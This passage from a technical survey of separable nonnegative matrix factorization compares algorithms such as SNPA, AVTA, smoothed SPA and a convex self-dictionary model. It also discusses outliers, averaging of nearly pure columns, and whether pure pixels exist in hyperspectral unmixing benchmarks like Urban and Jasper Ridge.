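SPA never found more than ten components. SNPA tolerated more noise than XRAY, especially with midpoints, which often tie in XRAY's score. SNPA also tolerated millions of times more noise than the theorem allows for components like these.

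Gillis also tested 20 components that were barely linearly independent, with an average condition number of 5,000. With random mixtures, SNPA found all of them up to a noise parameter of 0.0031, compared with 0.0001 for SPA. With midpoints, the limits were 0.016 for SNPA and 0.00011 for SPA, but both algorithms found 95 percent of the components up to nearly the same noise level (0.073 for SNPA and 0.074 for SPA). For well-conditioned components, the two algorithms usually selected the same columns, so SNPA's extra computing time did not improve the results.

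On Urban, an aerial image with 162 wavelengths and 94,249 pixels, Gillis selected eight columns with each algorithm. The relative error was 5.64 percent for SNPA, 6.82 for XRAY and 9.45 for SPA, and only SNPA separated grass from trees. SNPA took about a minute, XRAY half a minute and SPA less than half a second. The image has far more wavelengths than selected columns, so it tests SNPA's performance on similar materials rather than on too few dimensions.

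For text, Gillis recommends XRAY over SNPA because SNPA, like SPA, requires normalised columns. In unpublished tests by one of XRAY's developers, SNPA did no better than SPA on documents.

### Methods that need only a gap

SNPA can fail on the triangle above even though each corner is far from the hull of the others. The linear programs do not have this weakness. The version by Gillis and Luce requires only that $\kappa$, the distance from each component to the cone of the others, be positive. For the square, $\kappa = 0.25$ once each column is divided by its sum. If the centre is the only mixture, the program with $\rho = 1$ tolerates noise up to 0.0083 in the 1-norm. This is thousands of times more than SNPA's theorem allows, even after adjusting for the different norms and scales.

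*Robust Vertex Enumeration for Convex Hulls in High Dimensions* (Awasthi, Kalantari and Zhang, 2018) describes a method from computational geometry that needs less computation, the All Vertex Triangle Algorithm (AVTA). AVTA keeps a list of vertices and tests the data columns one by one against the convex hull of those vertices. If a column is close enough to the hull, AVTA discards it. Otherwise, the test yields a direction that separates the column from the hull, and the data column farthest in that direction is a new vertex, barring ties.

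Let $\gamma$ be the smallest distance from a vertex to the hull of the other vertices, divided by the largest distance between two data columns. Without noise, AVTA finds all $r$ vertices in order

$$n\,r\left(m + \frac{1}{\gamma^2}\right)$$

operations, whatever the number of dimensions. For the square, $\gamma = 0.5$, so the second term is only 4.

Noise can turn mixtures into vertices, which AVTA must then remove. Its guarantee then allows noise up to a quarter of the smallest distance from a true vertex to the hull of all other data columns, including the mixtures. In the triangle with its midpoint, that distance is 0.45, so AVTA tolerates noise up to 0.11, whereas SNPA can fail at any noise level. However, a near-copy of a pure column makes the distance tiny, and the linear programs have the same weakness without clustering.

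Awasthi and colleagues compared AVTA with FAW, the variant of T-SPA that revises its selections, on 500 noisy points in 50 dimensions. They increased the number of vertices from 10 to 100, and FAW's error rose sharply once there were more vertices than dimensions.

### Components inside the hull

None of these methods can find a component that is a mixture of other components, and such components are more likely when there are few dimensions. Nadisic and colleagues find them by also assuming that each data column contains at most $k$ components. Suppose $k = 2$ and a fourth component lies inside the triangle formed by three others. Columns on the line between a corner and the fourth component are evidence for it, because mixing two corners cannot produce them.

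Nadisic and colleagues' algorithm, BRASSENS, first runs SNPA to find the outer components. It then continues with a version of SNPA that allows at most $k$ positive weights, and removes any selected inner column that is a combination of at most $k$ of the others. The problem is NP-complete for any fixed $k \ge 2$. If no component is a combination of $k$ other data columns, the problem can be solved in polynomial time for fixed $k$, and BRASSENS finds the right components in noiseless data. They have no guarantee for noisy data.

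They tested it on the Urban image, reduced to three of its 162 wavelengths. SNPA selected five columns in 3.8 seconds. BRASSENS with $k = 2$ took 33 seconds and also selected five, one of them inside the hull of the others. BRASSENS separated the road from the dirt and roofs, which SNPA had combined in one component, but neither algorithm separated grass from trees.

### Weights that the data do not determine

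As with the rhombus in the first section, finding every component can still leave the weights of a mixed column undetermined. For the centre of the square and any $s$ between 0 and $\tfrac12$,

$$(0.5,\,0.5,\,2) = s\,\big[(0,0,2) + (1,1,2)\big] + \left(\tfrac12 - s\right)\big[(1,0,2) + (0,1,2)\big].$$

Each of the four components may therefore make up anything from none to half of this column, and all these answers fit exactly, so a better solver or cleaner data would not determine the weights. Columns on the sides of the square do have unique weights, because any contribution from a corner outside that side would move them into the interior.

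In general, the weights of a column can vary in up to $r - \text{rank}(W)$ independent directions. With five materials and three wavelengths, the weights of every pixel in the interior of the hull can vary in two independent directions. A map of how much grass or road each pixel contains then depends partly on which solution the solver returns.

Limiting the number of components per column removes much of this freedom. The column $(0.25, 0.25, 2)$ also has infinitely many recipes, but only one with at most two components, namely 75 percent $(0,0,2)$ and 25 percent $(1,1,2)$. The centre, where the diagonals cross, has two such recipes with no component in common. Each mixes the two corners of one diagonal in equal parts.

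## What can be done about outliers, and does averaging nearly pure columns help?

The methods so far look for the corners of the data, and a single corrupted column can be a corner. Take the four documents with their counts of "goal", "vote" and "year" again, and suppose that a page from a calendar, containing only the word "year", has slipped into the collection. After normalisation, the columns are:

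| | Sports | Politics | Third document | Fourth document | Calendar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Column | (0.8, 0, 0.2) | (0, 0.6, 0.4) | (0.4, 0.3, 0.3) | (0.53, 0.2, 0.27) | (0, 0, 1) |
| Length | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.58 | 0.63 | **1** |
| Length after projecting out the calendar | **0.8** | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.57 | 0 |

With $r = 2$, SPA picks the calendar page and then the sports document, so it misses politics. The noise theorems give no guarantee here, because $\varepsilon$ is the largest error in any column and one bad column is enough to exceed the limit. The linear programs have the same weakness. They give the calendar page a large diagonal entry because no combination of the other documents can reproduce it.

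The five columns, including the calendar page, are exactly separable with three components, so identifying the page as an outlier requires information other than its position.

### Keeping the columns that the data use

Gillis and Vavasis use the fact that mixtures contain components but not outliers. If there are $t$ outliers, their method has three steps:

1. Select $r + t$ columns with SPA.
2. Fit every data column as a nonnegative combination of the selected columns, with weights that sum to at most one.
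3. Add up the weights of each selected column over the whole data set, and keep the $r$ columns with the largest totals.

In the example, the sports document has a total of $1 + \tfrac12 + \tfrac23 = 2.17$, the politics document has $1 + \tfrac12 + \tfrac13 = 1.83$, and the calendar has 1. Without noise, an outlier that occurs once has a total of exactly 1, because only its own column uses it. A component's total is greater than 1 if it occurs in at least one mixture. The components and outliers must be linearly independent, so there can be at most $m - r$ outliers.

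Noise makes the condition stricter. Let $\sigma$ be the smallest singular value of the matrix of all components and outliers, and let $\bar\varepsilon$ be SPA's error bound for this matrix. Each fitted weight may then be wrong by up to $2(\bar\varepsilon + \varepsilon)/\sigma$. An outlier can gain this much in each of the $n$ columns, and a component can lose as much. Gillis and Vavasis therefore require that the total weight of every component in the mixed columns exceed

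$$2(2n - r - t)\,\frac{\bar\varepsilon + \varepsilon}{\sigma}.$$

For large $n$, the average share per column must therefore exceed about $4(\bar\varepsilon + \varepsilon)/\sigma$. If $\bar\varepsilon + \varepsilon$ is 1 percent of $\sigma$, a material must make up more than 4 percent of the average pixel. In an image with a million pixels, that is equivalent to more than 40,000 pure pixels of the material.

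A real but rare component fails this condition. If the calendar page were the only document on a real third topic, the matrix would be the same, so no algorithm could tell from the matrix whether to discard the page. Conversely, if a faulty sensor produces the same bad column 1,000 times, that column has a total of 1,000 and looks like a component.

Barbarino and Gillis list other remedies, such as removing outliers beforehand or computing a low-rank approximation that is robust to them. Another is a version of SPA that checks whether each selected column reduces the fitting error enough. That check also depends on how much of the data a column explains, so it can reject rare components as well as outliers.

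### What averaging gains

Many data sets contain several nearly pure columns for each component. SPA returns only one for each, with all its noise. Because SPA selects columns by length, it tends to pick a column whose noise points outwards. For Gaussian noise with standard deviation $s$ in every entry, the longest of $n$ noise vectors has length about $s\sqrt{2\log n}$ when the dimension is small, or about $3.7s$ for a thousand columns and $5.3s$ for a million. Additional copies of a pure column can therefore make SPA's estimate worse.

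Averaging uses the copies better. If $p$ columns have independent noise with variance $s^2$ in each entry, the variance of their average is

$$\frac{1}{p^2}\cdot p\,s^2 = \frac{s^2}{p},$$

so the standard deviation falls by a factor of $\sqrt p$. If the noise is the same in all $p$ columns, averaging changes nothing.

Averaging also does not remove impurity. Suppose column $i$ is $(1-\delta_i)w + \delta_i v_i$ plus noise, where $v_i$ is a mixture of other components. The average then differs from the component $w$ by

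$$\frac1p\sum_i \delta_i\,(v_i - w)$$

even after the noise has vanished. These errors usually do not cancel, since every mixture lies on the inner side of the corner. If all the columns contain 2 percent of the same other component at a distance of 1, and the noise in each column has a typical length of 0.2, averaging 25 columns reduces the typical error from 0.20 to about 0.045. With 100 columns it is about 0.028, and no number of columns brings it below 0.02.

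The best number of columns to average therefore depends on the noise. *Smoothed Separable Nonnegative Matrix Factorization*, by Nadisic, Gillis and Kervazo, gives the example of one pure column and another that is 99 percent pure. Without noise, it is best to use only the pure column. Averaging the two halves the noise variance but adds an error of 0.5 percent of the distance between the components, so averaging is more accurate once the typical noise length exceeds about 0.7 percent of that distance.

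### Averaging along a direction

In 2020, Bhattacharyya and Kannan published an algorithm for learning a latent simplex, the unknown simplex whose corners are the components. Nadisic, Gillis and Kervazo describe it as VCA with averaging. In each round, the algorithm picks a random direction in the space of the $r$ leading singular vectors, removes its part in the span of the components already found, and takes the inner product of each data column with the result. It then averages the $p$ columns whose inner products are largest in absolute value.

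Ideally, one would average every set of $p$ columns and look for the corners of this smoothed data set. With $n = 1{,}000$ and $p = 25$, there are nearly $5 \times 10^{49}$ such averages. But a linear function is largest on the average of the $p$ columns with the largest individual values, so ranking the columns by those values finds this average without computing all the others.

The guarantee requires at least $p$ columns near each component, with an impurity no larger than a tolerance tied to the noise. It measures noise by the largest singular value of the whole noise matrix, $\|N\|_2$. Expressed with $\mathcal{K}(W)$ and without constants, the theorem that Nadisic, Gillis and Kervazo cite gives

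$$\text{error} \;\lesssim\; r^4\,\mathcal{K}(W)\,\frac{\|N\|_2}{\sqrt p} \qquad\text{if}\qquad \|N\|_2 \;\lesssim\; \frac{\sqrt p\;\min_k \|w_k\|_2}{r^9\,\mathcal{K}(W)^2},$$

with probability at least $1 - c/r^{3/2}$ for some constant $c$. One corrupted column of length $L$ adds at most $L$ to $\|N\|_2$, and its effect on the bound shrinks with $\sqrt p$, whereas in SPA's theorem it would raise $\varepsilon$ to about $L$. But with ten components, $r^9$ is a billion, so the theorem covers only tiny amounts of noise. Nobody knows whether these powers of $r$ are necessary. With $p = 1$, the result also gives VCA a probabilistic guarantee under noise.

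Selecting columns by the absolute value of their inner products can mix columns from different components. If the components are $(-1, 0)$ and $(1, 0)$, their inner products with any direction have the same size, so the algorithm may average columns from both ends and return a point near the middle. Nadisic, Gillis and Kervazo's smoothed VCA instead selects the columns with either the $p$ largest or the $p$ smallest inner products, whichever group has the median farther from zero. It can also use the entry-by-entry median of the selected columns instead of their average. If a component has $p'$ pure columns, the average deteriorates as soon as $p$ exceeds $p'$, while the median still works as long as most of the selected columns are pure, which requires $p < 2p'$.

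Smoothed SPA uses the longest residual as the direction instead of a random one. With $p = 1$ it is identical to SPA, because no column can have a larger inner product with the longest residual than that residual has with itself. For $p > 1$ it has no guarantee, and an outlier can still determine the direction.

Nadisic, Gillis and Kervazo tested these methods on 1,000 mixtures of ten real spectra with 224 wavelengths. They drew the weights from Dirichlet distributions and counted a column as close to a component if it was more than 95 percent pure. The expected number of such columns per component depends strongly on the Dirichlet parameter:

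| Dirichlet parameter | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close columns per component | 77 | 59 | 27 | 7.5 |

With the parameter set to 0.05, smoothing reduced the error of both VCA and SPA when $p$ was well chosen. As $p$ grew, the error fell and then rose. When the noise exceeded 10 percent of the size of the data, smoothing helped even if $p$ was too large. The average was slightly better than the median under Gaussian noise for small $p$, but the median was generally better under Poisson noise, which arises when a sensor counts particles.

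### Averaging before the selection

Jin and colleagues smooth the whole data set first and then run SPA on the result. Their pseudo-point SPA (pp-SPA) works as follows:

1. Fit the best flat space of $r-1$ dimensions to the data, and project every column onto it.
2. For each projected column, find all columns within a radius $\Delta$, including itself. If there are fewer than $M$, delete the column; otherwise, replace it by their average.
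3. Run SPA on the averages.

In practice, they use $M = 3$ and set $\Delta$ to a fifth of the largest distance from any projected column to the mean. The deletion rule removes isolated outliers, but it also removes any component with fewer than three columns in its neighbourhood.

The projection removes the noise in all directions outside the simplex. When $m$ is much larger than $\log n$, the longest of $n$ Gaussian noise vectors in $m$ dimensions has length about $s\sqrt m$. The projection reduces this to about $s\sqrt{2\log n}$. For 1,000 columns with 50 entries each, the length falls from about $7.1s$ to about $3.7s$, without requiring extra pure columns.

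The averaging step does require multiple pure columns per component. If every component has somewhat more than $n^{1-c}$ pure columns, for some $c$ between 0 and 1, and $m$ is not too large compared with $n$, the relevant noise falls further to about $s\sqrt{2c\log n}$. With ten pure columns among 1,000, $c$ must be above $\tfrac23$, so the guaranteed reduction is at most 18 percent. The reduction is larger if a fixed fraction of all columns is pure.

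Jin and colleagues multiply this noise by their disputed factor for SPA, so the final error bounds do not hold as stated. Step 3 also needs T-SPA, because SPA cannot find all $r$ components in $r-1$ dimensions.

In the simulations, three components had ten pure columns each, and the other columns, 970 in most tests, were spread evenly over the triangle between the components. The full method had the lowest average error over 20 repetitions. Projection alone and averaging alone were both better than plain SPA, but with more than ten dimensions, averaging alone did worse than the version of SPA that checks each selected column. A plausible reason is that in high dimensions noise separates copies of the same column by a typical distance of $s\sqrt{2m}$, which leaves few neighbours to average.

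### A convex program that finds the groups

Smoothed VCA and smoothed SPA need to know how many columns to average, and use the same number for every component. Pan, Leplat and colleagues (2025), in *A Provably-Correct and Robust Convex Model for Smooth Separable NMF*, determine the groups from the data. They start from the self-dictionary program of Gillis and Luce, but minimise the sum of the squared diagonal entries:

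$$\min_{C}\; \sum_i C_{ii}^2 \quad\text{such that}\quad \Big\|x_j - \sum_i C_{ij}x_i\Big\|_1 \le 2\varepsilon, \quad 0 \le C_{ij} \le C_{ii} \le 1 \quad\text{for all } i, j.$$

Squaring makes it cheaper to spread weight over several copies. Two copies with diagonal entries of 1 and 0 cost 1, whereas two entries of $\tfrac12$ cost only $\tfrac12$. In a noiseless example with two copies of the first component, three of the second, one of the third and all three midpoints, the diagonal is

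$$\left(\tfrac12, \tfrac12,\; \tfrac13, \tfrac13, \tfrac13,\; 1,\; 0, 0, 0\right).$$

The positive entries mark the pure columns, and their sizes give the number of copies.

Suppose component $k$ has $p_k \ge 1$ pure columns, and let $\tilde r = \sum_k 1/p_k$. As in the argument for Hottopixx, the diagonal entries of these $p_k$ columns must sum to at least $1 - \eta$, where $\eta$ is of order $\varepsilon/(\kappa(1-\beta))$. Their squares then sum to at least $(1-\eta)^2/p_k$, which adds up to $(1-\eta)^2\,\tilde r$ over all components. Spreading the weight equally satisfies the constraints and costs $\tilde r$, so the best solution costs no more. This leaves at most about $2\eta\tilde r$ for the mixed columns and for any uneven spreading. No mixed column can therefore have a diagonal entry above $\sqrt{2\eta\tilde r}$, and no pure column can have one more than $\sqrt{2\eta\tilde r}$ below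 $(1-\eta)/p_k$. With $p_{\max}$ the largest $p_k$, the two kinds of column separate if

$$\varepsilon \;\lesssim\; \frac{\kappa\,(1-\beta)}{p_{\max}^2\,\tilde r}.$$

The recovery theorem of Pan and colleagues has this form. Grouping the selected columns by distance and averaging each group then recovers every component to within $\varepsilon$. The theorem's constant of 18 in the denominator looks too small, because the proof omits a factor of $1 + \kappa\beta$ and a square.

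If every component has $p$ pure columns, the noise limit is of order $\kappa(1-\beta)/(pr)$, so it becomes stricter as $p$ grows. Finding all of a component's pure columns is harder than finding one, and worst-case noise can be identical in all of them. Averaging these columns helps when their noise is independent. For Gaussian noise, Pan and colleagues show that the expected error falls by a factor of $\sqrt{p_k}$.

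Their implementation replaces the error limit with a penalty, since $\varepsilon$ is usually unknown. The user supplies $r$ and the total number of columns to keep, and a clustering step divides these columns into $r$ groups. Using the median of each group also limits the influence of outliers, as long as they are a minority in every group. In a test on data with five components, ten copies of each, and no noise or mixtures, the median recovered all components exactly with up to nine outliers, while the error of the average grew with each outlier added.

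Pan and colleagues also compared the convex model with SPA and smoothed SPA on three hyperspectral images with published reference spectra. The errors are relative to the size of the image and of the reference spectra:

| Image | Method | Error in reproducing the image | Error in the components |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jasper Ridge, $r = 4$ | SPA | 8.69% | 48.47% |
| | Smoothed SPA | 6.58% | 26.74% |
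| | Convex model | 4.93% | 6.23% |
| Urban, $r = 6$ | SPA | 10.3% | 66.8% |
| | Smoothed SPA | 8.01% | 43.9% |
| | Convex model | 6.64% | 12.7% |
| Samson, $r = 3$ | SPA | 6.07% | 11.4% |
| | Smoothed SPA | 4.19% | 2.59% |
| | Convex model | 4.12% | 2.60% |

Smoothed SPA reduces the component error by 34 to 77 percent compared with SPA, although Pan and colleagues tuned $p$ on the same images. The convex model does much better still on Jasper Ridge and Urban, but not on Samson. It took 10 to 30 minutes per image, compared with a few seconds for the other two methods, and on Urban it used only one pixel in nine to find the components.

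## How well does the pure-pixel assumption hold in hyperspectral images?

A hyperspectral camera measures how much light each patch of ground reflects at up to several hundred wavelengths. The measurements for one pixel form its spectrum, which is one column of $X$. Materials absorb different wavelengths, so grass, water and asphalt have different spectra. Satellite sensors with fine spectral resolution have to compromise on spatial resolution, as Vu Thanh explains, so a single pixel can cover several square metres and contain several materials. The components in $W$ are the spectra of pure materials, called endmembers, and the weights in $H$ are each material's share of a pixel, called its abundance.

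The linear model $X = WH + N$ is reasonable when each ray of light meets only one material on its way to the sensor. *Image Processing and Machine Learning for Hyperspectral Unmixing* (Rasti, Zouaoui and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a pixel that is 20 percent water, 50 percent soil and 30 percent tree by area. Its spectrum is the average of the three pure spectra, weighted by these percentages.

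### Where pure pixels are likely

If a square roof is 10 metres wide, with its edges parallel to a randomly placed grid of pixels $p$ metres wide, an average of $((10-p)/p)^2$ pixels lie entirely on the roof for $p \le 10$. That is 16 for 2-metre pixels and 1 for 5-metre pixels. With 8-metre pixels, the chance of getting even one is 1 in 16, and with pixels wider than 10 metres there are none. In the Urban image, which shows part of Copperas Cove in Texas, each pixel covers 2 by 2 metres, according to *Structured Sparse Method for Hyperspectral Unmixing* (2014). Its lawns and large roofs should therefore contain many pure pixels, but a narrow path may contain none.

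Finer resolution does not help when materials mix grain by grain, as minerals do in sand. Light then bounces between several materials before it reaches the sensor, so the linear model fails. Rasti and colleagues point out that some pixels in such a scene lie outside the simplex of pure spectra. A mixed pixel can therefore be a corner of the data.

Many materials also do not have a single spectrum. The spectrum of soil changes with moisture, that of leaves with the season, and both with shade and slope. An image may therefore contain thousands of pure soil pixels whose spectra form a cloud instead of a point. A method that looks for corners tends to return the most extreme variety of soil, or to return two varieties of soil and miss another material.

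Whether a pixel is pure also depends on what counts as a material. A brick is a reasonable endmember for someone mapping buildings, but Rasti and colleagues note that it is a mixture of clay, sand and concrete. Zhu (2017), in *Hyperspectral Unmixing*, lists reference solutions for the Urban scene with four, five and six endmembers. Cuprite, a mining area in Nevada, is one of the most popular test scenes. *Effective Spectral Unmixing via Robust Representation and Learning-based Sparsity* (2014) uses 12 endmembers for it, while *A Blind Multiscale Spatial Regularization Framework for Kernel-based Spectral Unmixing* (2019) gives 14.

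Specialists disagree about how often the assumption holds. Zhu calls the pure-pixel requirement "usually unreliable in practice", whereas Mizutani (2024), in *Endmember Extraction from Hyperspectral Images Using Self-Dictionary Approach with Linear Programming*, considers it reasonable. Methods that rely on it have probably been the most widely used for linear unmixing, and *Hyperspectral Unmixing Overview* (2012) suggests that this may be because they require little computation and are easy to understand.

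### The field's own algorithms

Boardman introduced the pure pixel index (PPI) in the 1990s. Like divide-and-conquer anchoring, it projects pixels onto random lines and counts how often each one lands at an end, and it has the same weaknesses, including vote splitting among similar pixels. If 100 almost identical grass pixels share a corner that receives 200 votes, each gets about 2, so PPI ranks a faulty pixel with 20 votes above all of them. Gillis and Vavasis consider this a serious problem for hyperspectral images, where large groups of similar pixels are common.

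N-FINDR looks for the $r$ pixels that span the simplex with the largest volume. It starts with any $r$ pixels and replaces one whenever this increases the volume. If the other corners stay fixed, the volume is proportional to the distance from the moving corner to the affine subspace through the others. This distance is convex, so it is largest at a vertex of the data's convex hull. Without noise, N-FINDR therefore stops only when all $r$ corners are pure, barring ties. But an outlier can add more volume than a pure pixel.

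Simplex volume maximisation (SiVM) also selects pixels that span a large volume, but adds them one at a time and never replaces them. It avoids computing a volume for every candidate by assuming that all components are equally far apart. If they are not, SiVM can select a mixed pixel even in clean data.

*On Hyperspectral Unmixing* (2021) notes that vertex component analysis (VCA), the relative of SPA that selects pixels using random directions, also resembles PPI. Unlike PPI, VCA cannot run out of vertices before finding $r$ of them, and near-copies do no harm because it doesn't matter which one VCA selects.

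### A synthetic comparison with SPA

Gillis and Vavasis compared PPI, VCA and SiVM with SPA on matrices with 200 rows and 20 components. They drew the entries of $W$ at random between 0 and 1, which gave an average condition number of 10.8, and in half of the tests they then changed the singular values to raise the condition number to 1,000. The mixtures were either all 190 midpoints between pairs of components, pushed outwards, or 200 random mixtures with Dirichlet weights. With the random mixtures, the data contained every pure column twice and had Gaussian noise on every entry. For each of the four combinations, they generated 10,000 matrices at 100 noise levels.

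The table shows the highest noise level at which each method found all 20 components in every matrix. The noise level is the length of the longest noise column as a percentage of the length of the longest component, using averages over the matrices.

| Components | Mixtures | SPA | PPI | VCA | SiVM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Condition number 10.8 | Midpoints | 8.9% | 6.2% | 0 | 4.4% |
| Condition number 10.8 | Random | 44% | 0 | 39% | 42% |
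| Condition number 1,000 | Midpoints | 0.8% | 0 | 0 | fails without noise |
| Condition number 1,000 | Random | 0.7% | 0 | 0 | fails without noise |

SPA tolerates the most noise in all four tests, but its lead over VCA and SiVM is small in the second, the easiest. VCA fails with midpoints because moving them even slightly outward turns all 190 into vertices. PPI fails with random mixtures because the votes for each pure column are divided between its two copies.

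A method with a zero in the table may still have found most of the components. With midpoints and a condition number of 1,000, PPI found more than 97 percent of them at noise levels up to 0.07 percent. VCA did so up to 0.7 percent and SPA up to 3.5 percent. SPA was also the fastest, taking about 0.01 seconds per matrix, compared with 0.05 for PPI and between 0.2 and 2.7 for VCA.

These tests do not include N-FINDR, but Gillis and Vavasis report that TRI-P's developers found TRI-P more accurate than N-FINDR on average. The tested version of TRI-P selects pixels by Euclidean length, as SPA does. All the synthetic matrices contain pure columns by construction, so the results only show how well the methods find pure pixels that exist.

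### Real scenes with reference spectra

Tests on real images compare each estimated spectrum $\hat w$ with a reference spectrum $w$, usually by the angle between them,

$$\theta = \arccos\frac{\hat w^\top w}{\|\hat w\|_2\,\|w\|_2}.$$

The angle between two spectra does not depend on brightness, so it is zero for a shaded and a sunlit pixel of the same material if their spectra differ only by a constant factor.

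Bottenmuller, Decencière and Dokladal (2026), in *Polyhedral Unmixing*, compared nine methods on three images. Samson is a small scene with soil, trees and water, Jasper Ridge also contains a road, and their version of Urban has six materials. SPA was not among the methods, but VCA was. These are the average angles in degrees for six of the nine:

| Method | Where its components come from | Samson | Jasper Ridge | Urban |
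|---|---|---|---|---|
| VCA | Single pixels | 5.7 | 20.5 | 29.7 |
| SISAL | Minimum volume | 8.0 | 11.4 | 23.1 |
| NMF-QMV | Minimum volume | 6.9 | 21.8 | 29.0 |
| EDAA | Weighted averages of pixels | 1.6 | 2.8 | 11.9 |
| UNMamba | Neural network | 2.7 | 5.2 | 7.9 |
| Polyhedral unmixing | Least-squares fit after clustering | 1.6 | 2.3 | 4.3 |

Bottenmuller and colleagues developed the last method themselves. It groups the pixels by their dominant material, estimates the abundances from the boundaries between the groups, and then computes the endmembers from the abundances. Its results depend on the clustering algorithm, and the team used a different one for each image. On Urban, the average angle ranged from 4.3 to 13.2 degrees across the five clustering algorithms they tried.

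VCA does badly on Jasper Ridge and Urban, but missing pure pixels are probably not the main reason. The two minimum-volume methods do not need pure pixels, yet NMF-QMV does about as badly as VCA on both images, and both minimum-volume methods do worse than VCA on Samson. EDAA can only average pixels, so its components lie within the convex hull of the data. Its estimate for the road in Jasper Ridge is still within 1.6 degrees of the reference spectrum, while VCA's is off by 30 degrees. The image therefore very likely contains pixels close to the reference spectrum that VCA does not select.

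Mizutani's results for Urban support the same conclusion. He counted the pixels within 9 degrees of each reference spectrum ("similar pixels" in the table) and compared several separable methods. Before computing angles, he subtracted each spectrum's mean, which removes what all the spectra have in common and makes the angles larger than those above. The table gives his results in degrees.

| Material | Similar pixels | SPA | Preconditioned SPA | VCA | SNPA | EEHT-C |
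|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asphalt | 939 | 37 | 37 | 29 | 23 | 17 |
| Grass | 16,435 | 64 | 12 | 74 | 49 | 10 |
| Tree | 14,122 | 8 | 8 | 28 | 8 | 6 |
| Roof 1 | 1,493 | 23 | 23 | 25 | 23 | 13 |
| Roof 2 | 70 | 31 | 31 | 91 | 80 | 34 |
| Soil | 1,491 | 30 | 30 | 56 | 30 | 6 |
| Average | | 32 | 23 | 50 | 35 | 14 |

More pixels resemble grass than any other material, but SPA's estimate for grass is off by 64 degrees. Preconditioning reduces the error to 12 degrees, so the image does contain suitable pixels that plain SPA failed to select. SNPA separated grass from trees in Gillis's earlier test with eight components, but with six components here, its estimate for grass is off by 49 degrees.

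EEHT is Mizutani's faster implementation of the version of Hottopixx that needs $r$ but not the noise level. It solves the linear program for a small set of pixels and adds others only where needed. EEHT-C then groups the pixels into clusters and returns the pixel closest to the centre of each cluster. If it instead returns the pixel with the largest diagonal entry, the average error rises from 14 to 42 degrees, even with the same linear program and clustering procedure. Much of EEHT-C's advantage over SPA therefore comes from choosing a typical pixel instead of an extreme one. The computation took about 10 hours.

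None of these methods gave satisfactory results on the full image. Mizutani first had to remove 2,955 isolated pixels, about 3 percent of the total. He defined a pixel as isolated if at most 10 percent of the image lay within 72 degrees of it. Raising this limit to 12.5 percent removed every pixel similar to Roof 1, a real material in the image.

The counts of similar pixels can also include mixed pixels. If two spectra are at right angles and equally long after subtracting their means, a pixel with 13 percent of the second material is still within 9 degrees of the first spectrum. If the two spectra are only 30 degrees apart, a pixel can contain as much as 30 percent of the second material and still be within 9 degrees of the first spectrum.

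### How independent are the reference spectra?

Nobody measured every patch of ground in these scenes. *Structured Sparse Method for Hyperspectral Unmixing*, which uses Urban and Jasper Ridge, describes choosing the reference spectra by hand from the image and checking that they resemble spectra in a United States Geological Survey library. A reference taken from the image will always have a close match there, even if the purest pixel is only 90 percent pure. Any later benchmark that uses such references favours methods that return pixels or averages of pixels, and it cannot show that pure pixels are missing.

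The library check puts only a loose limit on how impure a reference can be. Zhu warns that spectra of the same material can differ considerably between sensors and recording conditions. A mismatch with the library may therefore be due to the atmosphere, and a modest impurity may go unnoticed.

Mizutani's tests on Jasper Ridge and Samson also indicate how far real images are from the conditions in the theorems. He divided every pixel by its sum, took the pixel closest to each reference spectrum as the component, and fitted the other pixels as mixtures of these. The largest 1-norm error was about 0.61 for Jasper Ridge and 0.15 for Samson. The noise limits for the linear programs in the earlier table are all below 0.09, even for components with no wavelengths in common. With these components and weights, neither image satisfies any of the limits, so good results on these images cannot be credited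 to the theorems. A few unusual pixels may cause the largest error, and weights chosen to minimise it could make it smaller.

### Does a good fit mean that the pixels are pure?

With only two materials and no noise, mixtures of the two most extreme pixels reproduce every pixel in the image exactly, even if neither extreme pixel is pure. Suppose the pixels in an image of grass and soil range from 30 to 70 percent grass. A separable method returns the 30/70 and 70/30 mixtures as its endmembers, and the fitting error is zero. The resulting map shows a pixel with 70 percent grass as pure grass and a pixel with 60 percent grass as 75 percent.

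With three materials, the error can reveal that pure pixels are missing, but only for some patterns of mixing. If no pixel contains more than 80 percent of any material and all other combinations occur, the data form a triangle with its tips cut off. This shape has six corners, and no three pixels can reproduce all of them. If the endmembers are orthogonal with length one and the method selects every second corner, each of the other three is 0.2 away from its best fit. But if every pixel also contains at least 10 percent of each material, the data form a smaller triangle. Its corners are 80/10/10 mixtures, and they reproduce every pixel exactly.

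A low fitting error therefore means that the selected pixels enclose the data, whether or not they are pure. A high error can come from missing pure pixels, too few components, noise or nonlinear mixing, among other causes. The fitting error is also a poor guide to the accuracy of the endmembers. On Jasper Ridge, the convex model of Pan and colleagues had a 43 percent lower fitting error than SPA, but an 87 percent lower endmember error.

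Practitioners can look for missing pure pixels in other ways:

- **The shape of the data.** After a projection to two or three dimensions, pure pixels usually appear as dense groups at sharp corners. A flat or rounded edge where one expects a corner suggests that the purest mixtures are missing.
- **A minimum-volume fit.** If its corners lie well outside the data and still look like plausible spectra, the selected pixels may be mixtures. Noise and outliers can also push these corners outwards, so one should remove isolated pixels first, with the risk to rare materials seen in Urban.
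- **The location of the selected pixels.** A pixel in the middle of a large field is more likely to be pure than one on the boundary between a field and a road.
- **A coarser image.** Averaging blocks of 2 by 2 pixels hardly moves the corners if they come from large uniform patches. If the corners move inwards by more than the reduction in noise would explain, the materials occur in patches only a few pixels wide, and the original pixels may already be mixed.

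None of these checks can detect an intimate mixture that is the same everywhere. If a beach consists of two minerals in constant proportions, its spectra form a dense group at a sharp corner of the data, its pixels lie in the middle of a large patch of the image, and the corner doesn't move in the coarser image. Identifying the two minerals requires ground samples or a spectral library that contains both.

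## What do the selected columns mean when nothing is unmixed?

SPA returns $r$ columns from any matrix of rank at least $r$, whether or not the matrix has pure columns. If it has none, the selected columns cannot be the components, but they may still represent the rest of the data well. Finding the $r$ columns that do this best is the column subset selection problem. If the matrix $C$ holds the selected columns and $C^+$ is its pseudoinverse, the problem is

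$$\min_C\; \|X - CC^+X\|_F .$$

The product $CC^+X$ replaces every data column with the nearest linear combination of the selected columns, using coefficients of any sign. The error is the square root of the sum of squared entrywise differences from $X$. A CUR decomposition also selects rows and approximates $X$ by $CUR$, where $C$ contains columns of $X$, $R$ contains rows of $X$, and the small matrix $U = C^+XR^+$ minimizes the error for that choice of $C$ and $R$.

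| | Column subset selection | CUR | Separable NMF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps | Columns | Columns and rows | Columns |
| Coefficients | Any sign | Any sign | Nonnegative |
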